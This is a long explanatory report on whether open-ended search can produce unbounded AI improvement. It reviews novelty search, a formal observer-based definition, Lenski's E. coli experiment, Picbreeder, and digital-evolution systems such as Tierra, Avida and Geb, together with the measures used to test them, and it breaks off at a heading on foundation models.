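# Open-ended search as a route to unbounded improvement in AI

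## What open-ended search is and what is claimed for it

Open-ended search is automated search meant to keep producing new and interesting results, with no final goal at which it stops. The idea comes mainly from artificial life, a field which studies evolution by building simulated creatures and worlds, and it is modeled on the history of life on Earth. In most artificial intelligence (AI) research, by contrast, a researcher chooses a task and a score, and a program raises the score until the answer is good enough or progress stops. Advocates of open-ended search think a program with no such end point could keep developing new abilities without limit. Some also expect it to produce general AI, meaning roughly AI at least as smart as a human, or to drive an AI system that keeps improving itself. Judging these claims requires a few ideas from evolutionary computation, starting with how ordinary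 search works and why it fails.

### Search with an objective, and how it goes wrong

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to learn to walk. Its controller is a list of several hundred numbers, and the designer scores each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls. An evolutionary algorithm starts with, say, a hundred random controllers, scores them all and deletes the worst ninety. It then copies each survivor ten times, makes small random changes to the copies, and scores the new hundred. The process follows the outline of natural evolution, with random changes supplying variation, deletion acting as selection, and copying providing inheritance. Only the score, which the field calls an objective function or fitness function, determines which controllers survive.

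This works well on an easy problem but probably not here. A robot that throws itself forward lands a metre from the start, while a robot that shifts its weight from foot to foot, which is much closer to walking, covers no ground and is eliminated in the first round of selection. After some generations, the population consists of robots that lunge very well. Every small change to a lunge makes it worse, so the search has stalled at a local optimum, a solution better than all its neighbours, which in this case is far short of the best.

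Researchers call a problem deceptive when following a score uphill leads away from the solution they want. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and lets them go only if you first push them together. They loosely define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm does not solve in a reasonable time. They also report that specialists disagree about how much deception matters. Common remedies are to protect unusual candidates from competition or to lead the population through a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley argue that the first can still fail where dead ends are common, and that the second requires a designer who already knows the route.

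The weight-shifting robot is a stepping stone, a solution of little value in itself from which a better one can later be reached. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps only the current generation, so any stepping stone it drops is lost. Open-ended methods therefore tend to keep an archive of earlier solutions to which the search can return. They differ in what they put in it. Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's method, ignores the score and rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before. Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind, so an archive of walking robots might hold both the fastest tall thin one and the fastest short heavy one. Both approaches need a behaviour descriptor, the list of features the program uses to judge whether two solutions differ.

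### A formal definition

"New and interesting" is a vague standard, and the field has not settled on a better one: *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports no full consensus on how to define open-ended evolution. The most useful attempt for present purposes comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. They define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system turns out a sequence of artefacts, which may be designs, programs, scientific papers or the successive versions of a trained agent. The observer watches and tries to predict what will come. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing only the artefacts up to number t, and E for the average over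 chance. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)].$$

The first condition is that, with the observer's knowledge fixed at any moment, every later artefact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The second is that the observer predicts any given artefact more accurately after seeing more of the sequence before it. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

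In an informal example from Hughes and colleagues, a research laboratory meets both conditions, novelty and learnability. The artefacts are the laboratory's papers, and the observer is a student at another laboratory. To a student who knows only Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's equations are surprising, quantum mechanics is more surprising, and modern particle physics is more surprising still. Yet reading the earlier papers makes each later one easier to predict. A television that shows pure random noise fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, the next frame is no harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, surprises keep coming, but learnability fails because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

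Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a sequence of aircraft designs, and an alien engineer with vast aerospace knowledge might find nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering could find them both novel and learnable. The error measure captures interestingness, because observers try to predict what they care about. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix this measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. They concede that their learnability condition is strict, because the error has to fall with every additional artefact, and they suggest a looser version in which a rise only has to be unlikely.

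Both conditions also apply over an endless future, which nobody can observe. Hughes and colleagues therefore separate infinite open-endedness from the finite kind, which lasts up to some time horizon. One of their examples is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to plateau after about a month of training, so they class it as open-ended with a horizon of about one month. The distinction matters later because every experiment is finite, while the boldest claims are about infinite open-endedness.

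### What its advocates claim

Stanley and Lehman's case against objectives is the oldest and most general of these claims. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argue as a rule that the score for an ambitious goal is a poor guide to which way to go from far off, and that it becomes a worse guide as the goal becomes more ambitious. They later extended the argument beyond computing in a 2015 book. FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a set of reading notes with passages from the book, includes its central image of a traveller who crosses a misty lake on stepping stones and can see only the nearest ones. The first computers ran on vacuum tubes, which nobody developed with computers in mind, and microwave ovens came out of radar. Stanley and Lehman call a distant objective a false compass, and they hypothesize that almost no prerequisite of a major invention was invented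 for the sake of that invention.

Their best evidence from computing is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which of several variants should have offspring. One line of breeding produced a recognisable skull. Researchers then set pictures that visitors had bred as targets for the same algorithm, scoring each candidate by its likeness to the target. In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley called the typical best results after 30,000 generations "terrible". He added that a better image-matching score would have made things worse, because the pictures that led to the skull do not look like a skull. Visitors had picked those pictures because they found them interesting for other reasons.

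The search that found the skull had no target, but people used their own taste to make every choice, and a program that abandons objectives has to get its taste from somewhere. The engineers who built radar did have a goal, though it was not to make a microwave oven. Historical examples like this support pursuing many goals side by side and sharing results between them more clearly than they support having no goal. They also leave out the tubes and tinkering that led nowhere. Stanley and Lehman limit their own claim, accepting that objectives work when the goal is one step away and writing that novelty search is not a panacea.

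They then worked with Lisa Soros to turn the negative argument into a research programme. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes evolution on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that has been producing new forms of life for billions of years and shows no sign of finishing. They suggest that writing down such a process may be easier than engineering its products by hand, because the rules of evolution may be simpler than a brain. Open-endedness could then be a path to AI, or even "the path to AI". They acknowledge that, as of 2017, even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms "run out of steam pretty fast" and no program had shown a hint of nature's creativity.

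The most detailed version of the claim about general AI belongs to Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, contrasts two routes. On the manual route researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then face the enormous job of fitting dozens or hundreds of them together. On the other, they write an AI-generating algorithm, a simple program that learns to produce general AI from scratch. It rests on what he calls three pillars:

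- learning the architecture, meaning the layout of the neural network, instead of designing it by hand;
- learning the learning algorithm itself;
- generating the environments and training data from which agents learn.

Clune considers the third the hardest and least understood. A generator of environments needs some measure of a good environment, and "makes agents more intelligent" does not work as one. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, that nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores, because every bacterium would score zero. He also does not expect competition between agents in a fixed world to be enough, since no amount of practice at Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry. He prefers an open-ended generator that keeps producing both new challenges and agents that can solve them. In nature, gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and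 cheetahs created one for the microbes that live inside them. Clune expects that general AI would eventually appear among the solutions to such a growing set of challenges.

Clune gives two main reasons for taking this seriously. The first is a trend toward replacing hand-designed parts of AI systems with learned ones, as happened with features in computer vision from about 2012. He expects the same to happen to the machinery of learning. The second is that Darwinian evolution produced the human mind, which shows that a simple process can do so. Clune grants that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", so the practical question is whether researchers can find an abstraction of it that needs far less. He thought, with high uncertainty, that his route was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he expected the manual route to produce better systems in the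 near to middle term.

By 2024 the gains had come mainly from foundation models, large neural networks that companies train on internet-scale data. Hughes and colleagues start from this progress and claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence, a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. It would have to keep finding things that people have not found, in a form that people can learn from. They argue that a model trained once on a fixed dataset cannot do this indefinitely, because an observer who has modelled the same data will eventually find nothing new in its output. A bigger dataset is unlikely to help, since people seldom record the guesses and failures through which ideas develop. The system will have to generate its own data by testing its attempts against some source of evidence, as scientists do. They add that foundation models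 supply what earlier open-ended programs lacked, a way to judge what people find interesting, and that only a few steps may remain.

This is an argument that open-endedness is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended to human players because it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, but it only ever played Go. Their forecast that scaling up passive training would soon plateau is a separate claim, which they state as a belief.

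### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The boldest version of the idea joins all of this into a loop in which a program poses problems, solves them, and stores the solutions, and each solution opens further problems. If some of the solutions are better ways of building AI, the program can apply them to itself. Self-rewriting systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are small-scale attempts at this. Clune expected general AI to speed up science, including AI research. But "endless improvement" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

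The formal definition addresses whether novelty continues, and meeting it establishes little else. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that helps it perform better. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated community of language-model agents, gives an example. Agents in two of its experimental conditions produced new artefacts at higher rates than those in the condition labelled Core, but they built less on earlier artefacts, and their artefacts scored lower for complexity (0.63 and 0.60 on average, against 0.68).

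A system's capability, measured by the range and difficulty of the tasks it completes, can keep rising forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If a system scores 100 and then gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the one before, it improves forever but never passes 120. The claims about general AI need capability to rise well past the human level, so continued improvement alone is not enough to support them.

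Improvement compounds when each gain makes the next one easier or larger, so that the rate of improvement itself rises. Yearly gains might grow from 10 points to 12 to 14.4, for example. A system that gains 10 points every year will also pass any level in time, but it never speeds up. The more dramatic predictions about self-improving AI depend on compounding, which neither endless novelty nor steadily rising capability implies.

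No single kind of evidence addresses all three questions, so the report considers each kind separately. Biological and cultural history is the only record long enough to provide much evidence on whether novelty can last, but nobody can rerun it with one ingredient removed. Simulations can be rerun over many generations, but their worlds are so simple that high capability has little room to appear. A controlled experiment can show that an archive or a generated environment raises a score, though it usually ends too early to reveal a later plateau. Mathematical theory can prove that a limit exists under stated assumptions, but not that a real system satisfies them. The most direct observations of compounding come from AI companies that use their own models to build the next ones. These observations have no control group, and much of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own accounts.

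## Evolution and human culture as evidence that novelty can continue

The case for unbounded innovation starts from evolution and human culture, which already seem to show it. The history of invention provides examples of stepping stones, earlier innovations that later ones build on. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) adds a biological example, the left-right symmetry of the body, which emerged in flatworms and became the basis for vast numbers of later animals. The argument is that if nature and culture work this way, a program could too.

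Most of the record of evolution and human culture is impossible to measure, but researchers have measured two small parts of it: a laboratory population of bacteria that has been evolving since 1988, and Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures.

### Fitness without a ceiling

The biologist Richard Lenski started the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with twelve flasks of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one strain. Every 24 hours, the laboratory moves 0.1 ml from each flask into 9.9 ml of fresh medium containing a little glucose. After this hundredfold dilution, the bacteria double about 6.6 times before the food runs out, or roughly 2,400 generations a year. Lenski took the bacteria through 75,000 generations, according to Michigan State University's *The Long-Term Evolution Experiment continues to reveal how chance and adaptations intertwine* (2025). *Return of the coli*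 (Barrick, 2025) reports that they went through another 7,000 in Texas before the experiment returned to Michigan.

The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations, and the frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw the ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. A marker makes one form red colonies and the other white, so researchers can measure how fast each grew by counting colonies before and after. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. At a fitness of 1.5, the evolved bacteria double fifteen times while the ancestor doubles ten times.

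Nothing in the daily routine changes, so one might expect the bacteria to run out of ways to improve. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski tested this in 2013 on 50,000 generations of data. They fitted two curves, both of which slow down over time. One is a hyperbola, which levels off at a maximum:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431}$$

The other is a power law, which has no maximum:

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

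Here *w* is the average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The hyperbola stays below 1.7007, because the fraction multiplying 0.7007 is always below 1. The two formulas give the following values. Those after 50,000 generations are extrapolations.

| Generations | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 1.64 |
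| 100,000 | 1.81 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 1.70 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.80 | 1.70 |

The power law fitted better, and it grows extremely slowly. Once *t* is large, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by 10 to the power 0.095, or about 1.24. On this curve the bacteria reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or some 120 years of daily transfers, and three times its fitness after about 20 million generations, or more than 8,000 years. Improvement never stops, but it keeps slowing down rather than compounding.

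The power law also did well at prediction, which is a harder test than fit. When both models were fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted later fitness, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated it. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then ran more than 1,100 new competitions on nine of the populations. Fitness rose 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the hyperbola. The gain was slightly larger in the second half of that period, although the difference was well within the noise.

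The power law's advantage over the hyperbola is smaller than the forecasts suggest. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, re-analysed the 2013 data and got an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.701 for a power law and 0.682 for the hyperbola. The power law also fit better when they defined fitness differently. But fitting better than one curve with a ceiling doesn't rule out every ceiling, and a slightly higher or more distant one could look the same for 60,000 generations. Bacteria also can't divide infinitely fast. Lenski and colleagues answer that the power law, extended millions of generations ahead, still gives growth rates that some bacterial species reach under ideal conditions. The experimenters' summary, in The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *What We’ve Learned about Evolution from the LTEE*, is that fitness can increase "forever",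 or at least for a very long time.

Two effects plausibly explain the slowdown. A beneficial mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit, and bacteria with different beneficial mutations compete, so some of those mutations disappear. Lenski's group built a model from these effects that produced a power law. Some populations also evolved much higher mutation rates, which is the nearest thing in the experiment to a process that improves its own ability to improve. Those populations gained fitness faster, but average fitness gains across all the populations still slowed. The pattern may extend beyond bacteria, since Wiser (2015) found the same power law in simulated evolution.

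### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In the experiment's most famous result, cells in one of the twelve flasks evolved the ability to eat citrate after about 15 years. The medium contains citrate, but the ancestral strain could not use it as food in these conditions. The citrate eaters took over most of their population and then diversified. Lenski and colleagues left this flask out of the later fitness tests because the standard competition doesn't work on citrate eaters. The fitness curve therefore shows steady improvement at a fixed task but leaves out the evolution of this new ability.

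Cells that couldn't eat citrate survived alongside the citrate eaters, living on glucose and on carbon compounds that the citrate eaters released. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that the two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the cells that couldn't eat citrate died out. This is a small case of the niche creation that Clune hopes to reproduce, though here the niche later closed.

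It is uncertain how much we can learn about innovation in general from the citrate-eating *E. coli*. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) write in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it is unclear why the ability took so long to appear and why, after 30 years, it had appeared in only one flask. It may have needed a rare sequence of earlier mutations, which would make it a good example of stepping stones, but Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that explanation in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. One success in twelve flasks is too little evidence to estimate how often such innovations occur or whether they will continue.

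### Gould's argument that complexity can rise without a push

The most complex living things have become far more complex over billions of years, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his 1996 book *Full House* that this doesn't show that evolution favours complexity. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, so random change can only make a lineage that starts there more complex. As lineages multiply and change at random, some end up far from this minimum, and the maximum complexity rises even if no individual change is biased towards complexity. The typical organism stays near the minimum, and most living things are still bacteria.

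In a toy model, a lineage starts at level 0, the minimum, and moves up or down one level at each step with equal probability, except that at level 0 it always moves up. After *t* steps its average level is about 0.8 times the square root of *t*, or about 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. The average keeps rising, ever more slowly, even though the rules don't favor moving up above level 0 and the lineage is still most likely to be near the bottom.

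If Gould is right, the rise of complexity is poor evidence for a creative mechanism that programmers could copy. It might come from random wandering plus an enormous number of organisms and a very long time, both of which are in short supply on a computer. His argument does less to undermine the idea that a search can find complex forms without aiming for them, since wandering does eventually reach them.

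Richard Dawkins, reviewing the book in 1997, replied that Gould had measured the wrong thing. Dawkins defined progress as the accumulation of features that suit an organism to its way of life. By that standard, he argued, arms races between predators and prey or parasites and hosts push evolution in a consistent direction for long periods. His reply works well for adaptation but less well for complexity, since a race for speed need not make an animal more complex overall.

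Another reply looks for evidence that selection favours complexity. If it did so everywhere, the minimum complexity of life should rise too, and descendants should tend to be more complex than their ancestors even in lineages that start well above the minimum. The survival of simple bacteria is evidence against selection for complexity across all life, but selection could still favour complexity in some lineages and simplicity in others, such as parasites that lose organs they no longer need.

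Lenski's flasks provide a little direct evidence. In one of them, a single strain evolved into two types, one forming large colonies and the other small, which coexisted for thousands of generations. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* presents this as proof that evolution can favour increasing complexity even in a simple, well-mixed environment. This is a counterexample to the idea that complexity arises only by drift. But the complexity is in the community of two interacting types, while Gould was writing about the complexity of organisms over the whole history of life.

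### What one history of life can prove

Clune points out that evolution produced the human mind. This is a strong existence proof, but it does not show that the process is endless. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, a few billion years of novelty is open-endedness up to a very long horizon.

The evolutionary record also doesn't show how likely its outcomes were. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again, and he expected a radically different result, in a passage quoted by *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, holds that evolution is much more predictable, because separate lineages keep arriving at the same solutions. For example, bacteria and archaea, two distinct groups of microbes, each evolved a rotating motor that drives a tail. Repeated solutions are good evidence that some outcomes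 are easy to reach, but they don't show how likely human-level intelligence was, because it evolved only once. There is also a selection effect, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to study the record. We would therefore see the same history even if intelligence almost never evolved.

No one can tell from the evolutionary record which features of evolution a program must copy to keep producing novelty. Life on Earth had all of these at once: a huge population, a rich physical world, competition between species, and genes that could grow longer. A program that copies only some of them may stall, and the stall would not show which missing feature caused it.

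### Picbreeder and the skull that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder is closer to a controlled experiment, although it depends on people. Visitors chose parents from 15 pictures at a time. A visitor who liked a result could publish it, and anyone else could continue breeding from there. People tire quickly, and a typical session with this kind of program lasts only 10 to 20 generations (Woolley and Stanley, 2013, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*). By sharing pictures, visitors built lineages much longer than any one person would have had the patience for.

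A neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. The networks started small, and mutation occasionally added connections and neurons, so later pictures could build on patterns from earlier ones. Nearly all possible networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a butterfly after 90 generations and the skull after 74.

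In the skull's lineage, left-right symmetry appeared between about the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull. A face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth came later, and the skull developed from that. Each of these earlier pictures happened to contain a feature the skull would need.

All 20 of Woolley and Stanley's attempts to evolve the skull as a target failed, whereas the visitors had reached it in 74 generations. Another kind of search with a target can succeed, however. Kumar and colleagues gave the same target to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical weights to reduce its error. It failed on the evolved network's original layout, but reproduced the skull essentially perfectly after they rearranged the network into regular layers.

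### What the two skulls look like inside

Kumar and colleagues then compared the insides of the two networks. Because every neuron responds to every pixel, they could draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons handle the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network draws the two sides of the face separately, and nothing in it is symmetric until the final layer.

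Changing some single weights in the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the network trained to draw the same skull, changing any single weight merely distorted the picture. A stepping stone is useful to open-ended search only if small changes to it can produce something new and meaningful, so only the Picbreeder network is a good starting point for breeding a new face, even though both draw the same skull.

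The result comes from a toy problem. Kumar and colleagues examined only the skull and two other Picbreeder images in depth, and they do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better than ordinary training. Visitors also published and bred from the pictures they liked, so the famous ones may come from unusually well-organised networks. The cause is uncertain too, because the Picbreeder networks differ from the trained ones in two ways: people chose them, and they grew from small beginnings. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that human choice matters. When they used the same growing networks to pursue Picbreeder images as targets, the results had more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same tangled structure, but they present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that more data might fix it. For example,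 GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right.

### What the visitors supplied

An algorithm that replaced Picbreeder's visitors would need several of their abilities. Visitors could recognise things from experience, as when someone who has seen thousands of faces notices that a blob has eyes. They could change goals, so someone breeding an egg could switch to a teapot when one turned up. They also had hunches about which strange shapes were worth keeping, without needing a written rule.

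Woolley and Stanley tested how much such judgment helps on a different problem, evolving a controller that steers a simulated robot through a maze with misleading dead ends. A person picked promising robots and then asked the program for ordinary offspring, a short burst of novelty search or some direct optimisation. This combination was three to four times faster than novelty search alone, and eight to ten times faster in clock time, even counting the time the person took to decide. A person can easily spot which robots in a maze are getting somewhere interesting, but it is far from clear that anyone could do the same for a half-finished theory or a new way to train AI.

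People did all the choosing in Picbreeder, so it cannot show that an algorithm could supply such judgment. It also did not test whether novelty is endless. Kumar and colleagues write that visitors could go on finding new images indefinitely, but that describes the site's design. Hughes and colleagues suggest foundation models as a substitute for human taste, but these models learn from what people have written and may be much less useful once a search reaches things that no one has yet found interesting.

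## Long runs of digital evolution

Unlike the history of life, digital evolution can be rerun, and it doesn't rely on people to choose the results, as Picbreeder does. A researcher writes a small program that copies itself, makes the copying slightly unreliable, and leaves the computer running. Programs that copy themselves faster become common, and the others disappear. Some runs have lasted for hundreds of millions of births. Most stopped producing anything new fairly early, and researchers still argue about why.

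### Tierra and its parasites

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. He wrote one 80-instruction program that found its own beginning and end, claimed a block of free memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy as a separate program. Programs took turns on the processor. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted some of them, starting mostly with the oldest. Occasional random changes to the code served as mutations.

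Programs only 45 instructions long, with no copying routine, soon appeared in Tierra. A Tierra program can run instructions in another program's memory, so these parasites copied themselves using their neighbours' copying routines. They had less to copy, so they multiplied faster than their hosts until hosts became scarce. Resistant hosts then spread, and so did programs that captured a parasite's processor time to copy themselves. Ray had planned none of this. In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 magazine feature, the physicist Christoph Adami calls Tierra a "proof of concept" that programs can evolve.

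The burst of new survival strategies in Tierra did not last. Later changes were mostly refinements, especially shorter code, and the smallest self-copying program had 22 instructions. The burst most likely ended because Tierra offered so few resources. Programs needed only memory and processor time, and a shorter program needed less of both. The only other thing to exploit was a neighbouring program's code, and evolution was shortening it to the minimum.

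### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

In 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, a program that completes a computation, such as adding two numbers, earns extra processor time and so copies itself faster. Adami wanted an experimental system comparable to Richard Lenski's bacteria, and Lenski joined the best-known Avida experiment, published in 2003.

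In the experiment, Lenski's team studied how evolution could produce a complicated function called EQU, which compares two binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. Avida's only logic instruction is NAND, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move numbers between them. The team rewarded nine logic functions, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND a function required. Fifty populations started from a program that could copy itself but perform none of the nine, and 23 of them evolved EQU. The team then ran fifty more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it.

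No particular simpler function was essential, since some populations still evolved EQU when the team removed the rewards for one or two of the others. Some mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they first appeared. The experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations of stepping stones, because no population evolved EQU when it was the only function rewarded, as Stanley and Lehman would predict. But the successful populations depended on a graded list of rewards, which people had written knowing that EQU was the goal. EQU was also the last function on the list, so a population that had mastered it could become more efficient but had no harder function to learn.

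### Counting what survives

By the late 1990s the field needed a way to tell whether evolution in such a world was continuing. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, start from the idea that a useful innovation persists. They choose a unit to follow, which they call a component and which might be a gene, a whole genome or a family of species. Each component's activity, *a*, is the number of time steps for which it has existed. If *D* is the number of components present, total and mean activity are

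$$A(t)=\sum_i a_i(t), \qquad \bar{A}(t)=\frac{A(t)}{D(t)}$$

New activity measures how fast useful innovations arrive. It is the total activity of components that have only just lasted long enough to look useful, divided by *D*.

Some components last by luck, so the method needs a control. Alongside the real run, the researchers run a "neutral shadow" in which births and deaths happen at the same moments, but the computer picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. Activity in the shadow cannot be due to usefulness, so they subtract it from the real run's total.

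This gives three classes of system. In class 1, there is no activity beyond the shadow's. In class 2, useful new components keep appearing, but diversity and mean activity stay bounded, so old ones disappear as fast as new ones arrive. In class 3, new activity continues and total activity grows without bound.

The table compares three small hypothetical worlds at steps 100 and 1,000. In all three, any gene that lasts two steps counts as having lasted longer than chance would allow. In the first, one new gene arrives every step and lasts three steps. In the second, one original gene survives forever while the others last two steps each. In the third, a new gene arrives every ten steps and no gene is ever lost.

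| World | Total activity | Mean activity | Median activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant turnover | 6 → 6 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Turnover with one survivor | 103 → 1,003 | 34 → 334 | 2 → 2 |
| Accumulation | 550 → 50,500 | 55 → 505 | 55 → 505 |

The first world is in class 2 and the third is in class 3. The second also qualifies for class 3 because its total activity grows and new genes appear steadily, even though a single old gene accounts for all the growth.

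Bedau and his co-authors applied the test to the fossil record and to Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. Echo fell in class 1 or class 2 at every setting they tried. The fossil record, with 7,111 families of organisms in the larger of two datasets, fell in class 3. They suspected that no artificial system then in existence would reach class 3.

This comparison is uneven. Fossils have no shadow run, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. They acknowledge that recent rocks preserve more than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. Their formal definition of "unbounded" requires a statistic to grow at least in proportion to time, so a statistic that followed the power law of bacterial fitness would rise forever and still count as bounded.

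### Geb, the simulation that passed

Alastair Channon designed Geb for this kind of open-ended evolution. Its world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each with room for one agent. An agent's genes build a small neural network that can make it turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front or kill it. The network's inputs come from the networks of nearby agents. There is no fitness score, and agents die only when other agents kill or replace them. Every agent starts with a single-bit genome.

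In every run that Channon describes in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, the first dominant species succeeded by spinning in tight circles while trying to mate and kill at once. Its members used each other's signals to keep spinning. "Rebels" then evolved that picked up those signals, turned towards the spinners and attacked. After that, most of the networks were too tangled to understand, and Channon could say only that later agents shared features with earlier ones but were different.

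From that point, evolution had to be judged statistically. In a typical run of six million steps and more than 580 million births, total and mean activity kept climbing, well above the shadow's, and new activity stayed positive. Geb became the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. Three of the twenty runs went wrong, two through near-extinction and one because the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population.

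Channon then found two faults in the test Geb had passed. One was the single-survivor problem, which he fixed by requiring the median to rise as well as the mean. The other was that the shadow also evolves, so after millions of steps it no longer resembles the run it is meant to control for. He began resetting the shadow to match the real run every 1,000 steps and normalising each gene's activity separately. Geb passed again, this time with five failures in twenty runs. In a later paper, *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon writes that no other self-contained artificial system has matched this result.

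### What the test can miss

Stout and Spector tried to get systems that were plainly not lifelike to pass the test. They used random drift, fixed fitness functions and fitness functions that changed at intervals, and none passed. This is good evidence that the test is hard to pass by accident, but weaker evidence that passing means what people hope it means.

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues argue in *The MODES Toolbox* that it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without resembling what anyone means by open-ended. Even the median can mislead, because if just over half the genes in a world never change, it rises forever whatever the rest do. The record of what persists also depends on what the researcher chooses to count. Channon first counted the complete rules that build Geb's networks, then sensibly switched to counting parts of those rules, because a harmless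 mutation in one part of a rule would reset the whole rule's counter to zero.

Dolson and colleagues prefer to measure degrees of open-endedness with four separate quantities. They first filter out short-lived mutants by keeping only components that still have descendants a fixed number of generations later. They then record:

- change, the number of surviving components that were absent from the previous snapshot;
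- novelty, the number that have never appeared in any earlier snapshot;
- complexity, the largest number of positions in any one genome whose removal or replacement lowers fitness;
- ecology, the Shannon entropy of the mix, which is higher when there are more types and they are more evenly balanced.

If the survivors in three successive snapshots are A and B, then B and C, then A and C, the third snapshot scores 1 for change and 0 for novelty, because A had already appeared in the first. Two equally common types have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. Channon objects that the filter cannot separate useful components from those that persist by luck. Dolson and colleagues accept that it lets some random drift through, but see this mostly as an advantage because drift is part of evolution.

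Lisa Soros used an early version of these measures on Chromaria, a world of coloured circles. To reproduce, a circle must find a region that matches its own colours and plant itself there, which changes the environment for later circles. Soros removed three features in turn: the minimum requirement for reproducing, the ability of new types to create new places where that requirement can be met, and the circles' control over where they settle. According to Dolson and colleagues, she found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria need all three. The result may not hold in other worlds.

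### Foundation models as judges and as authors

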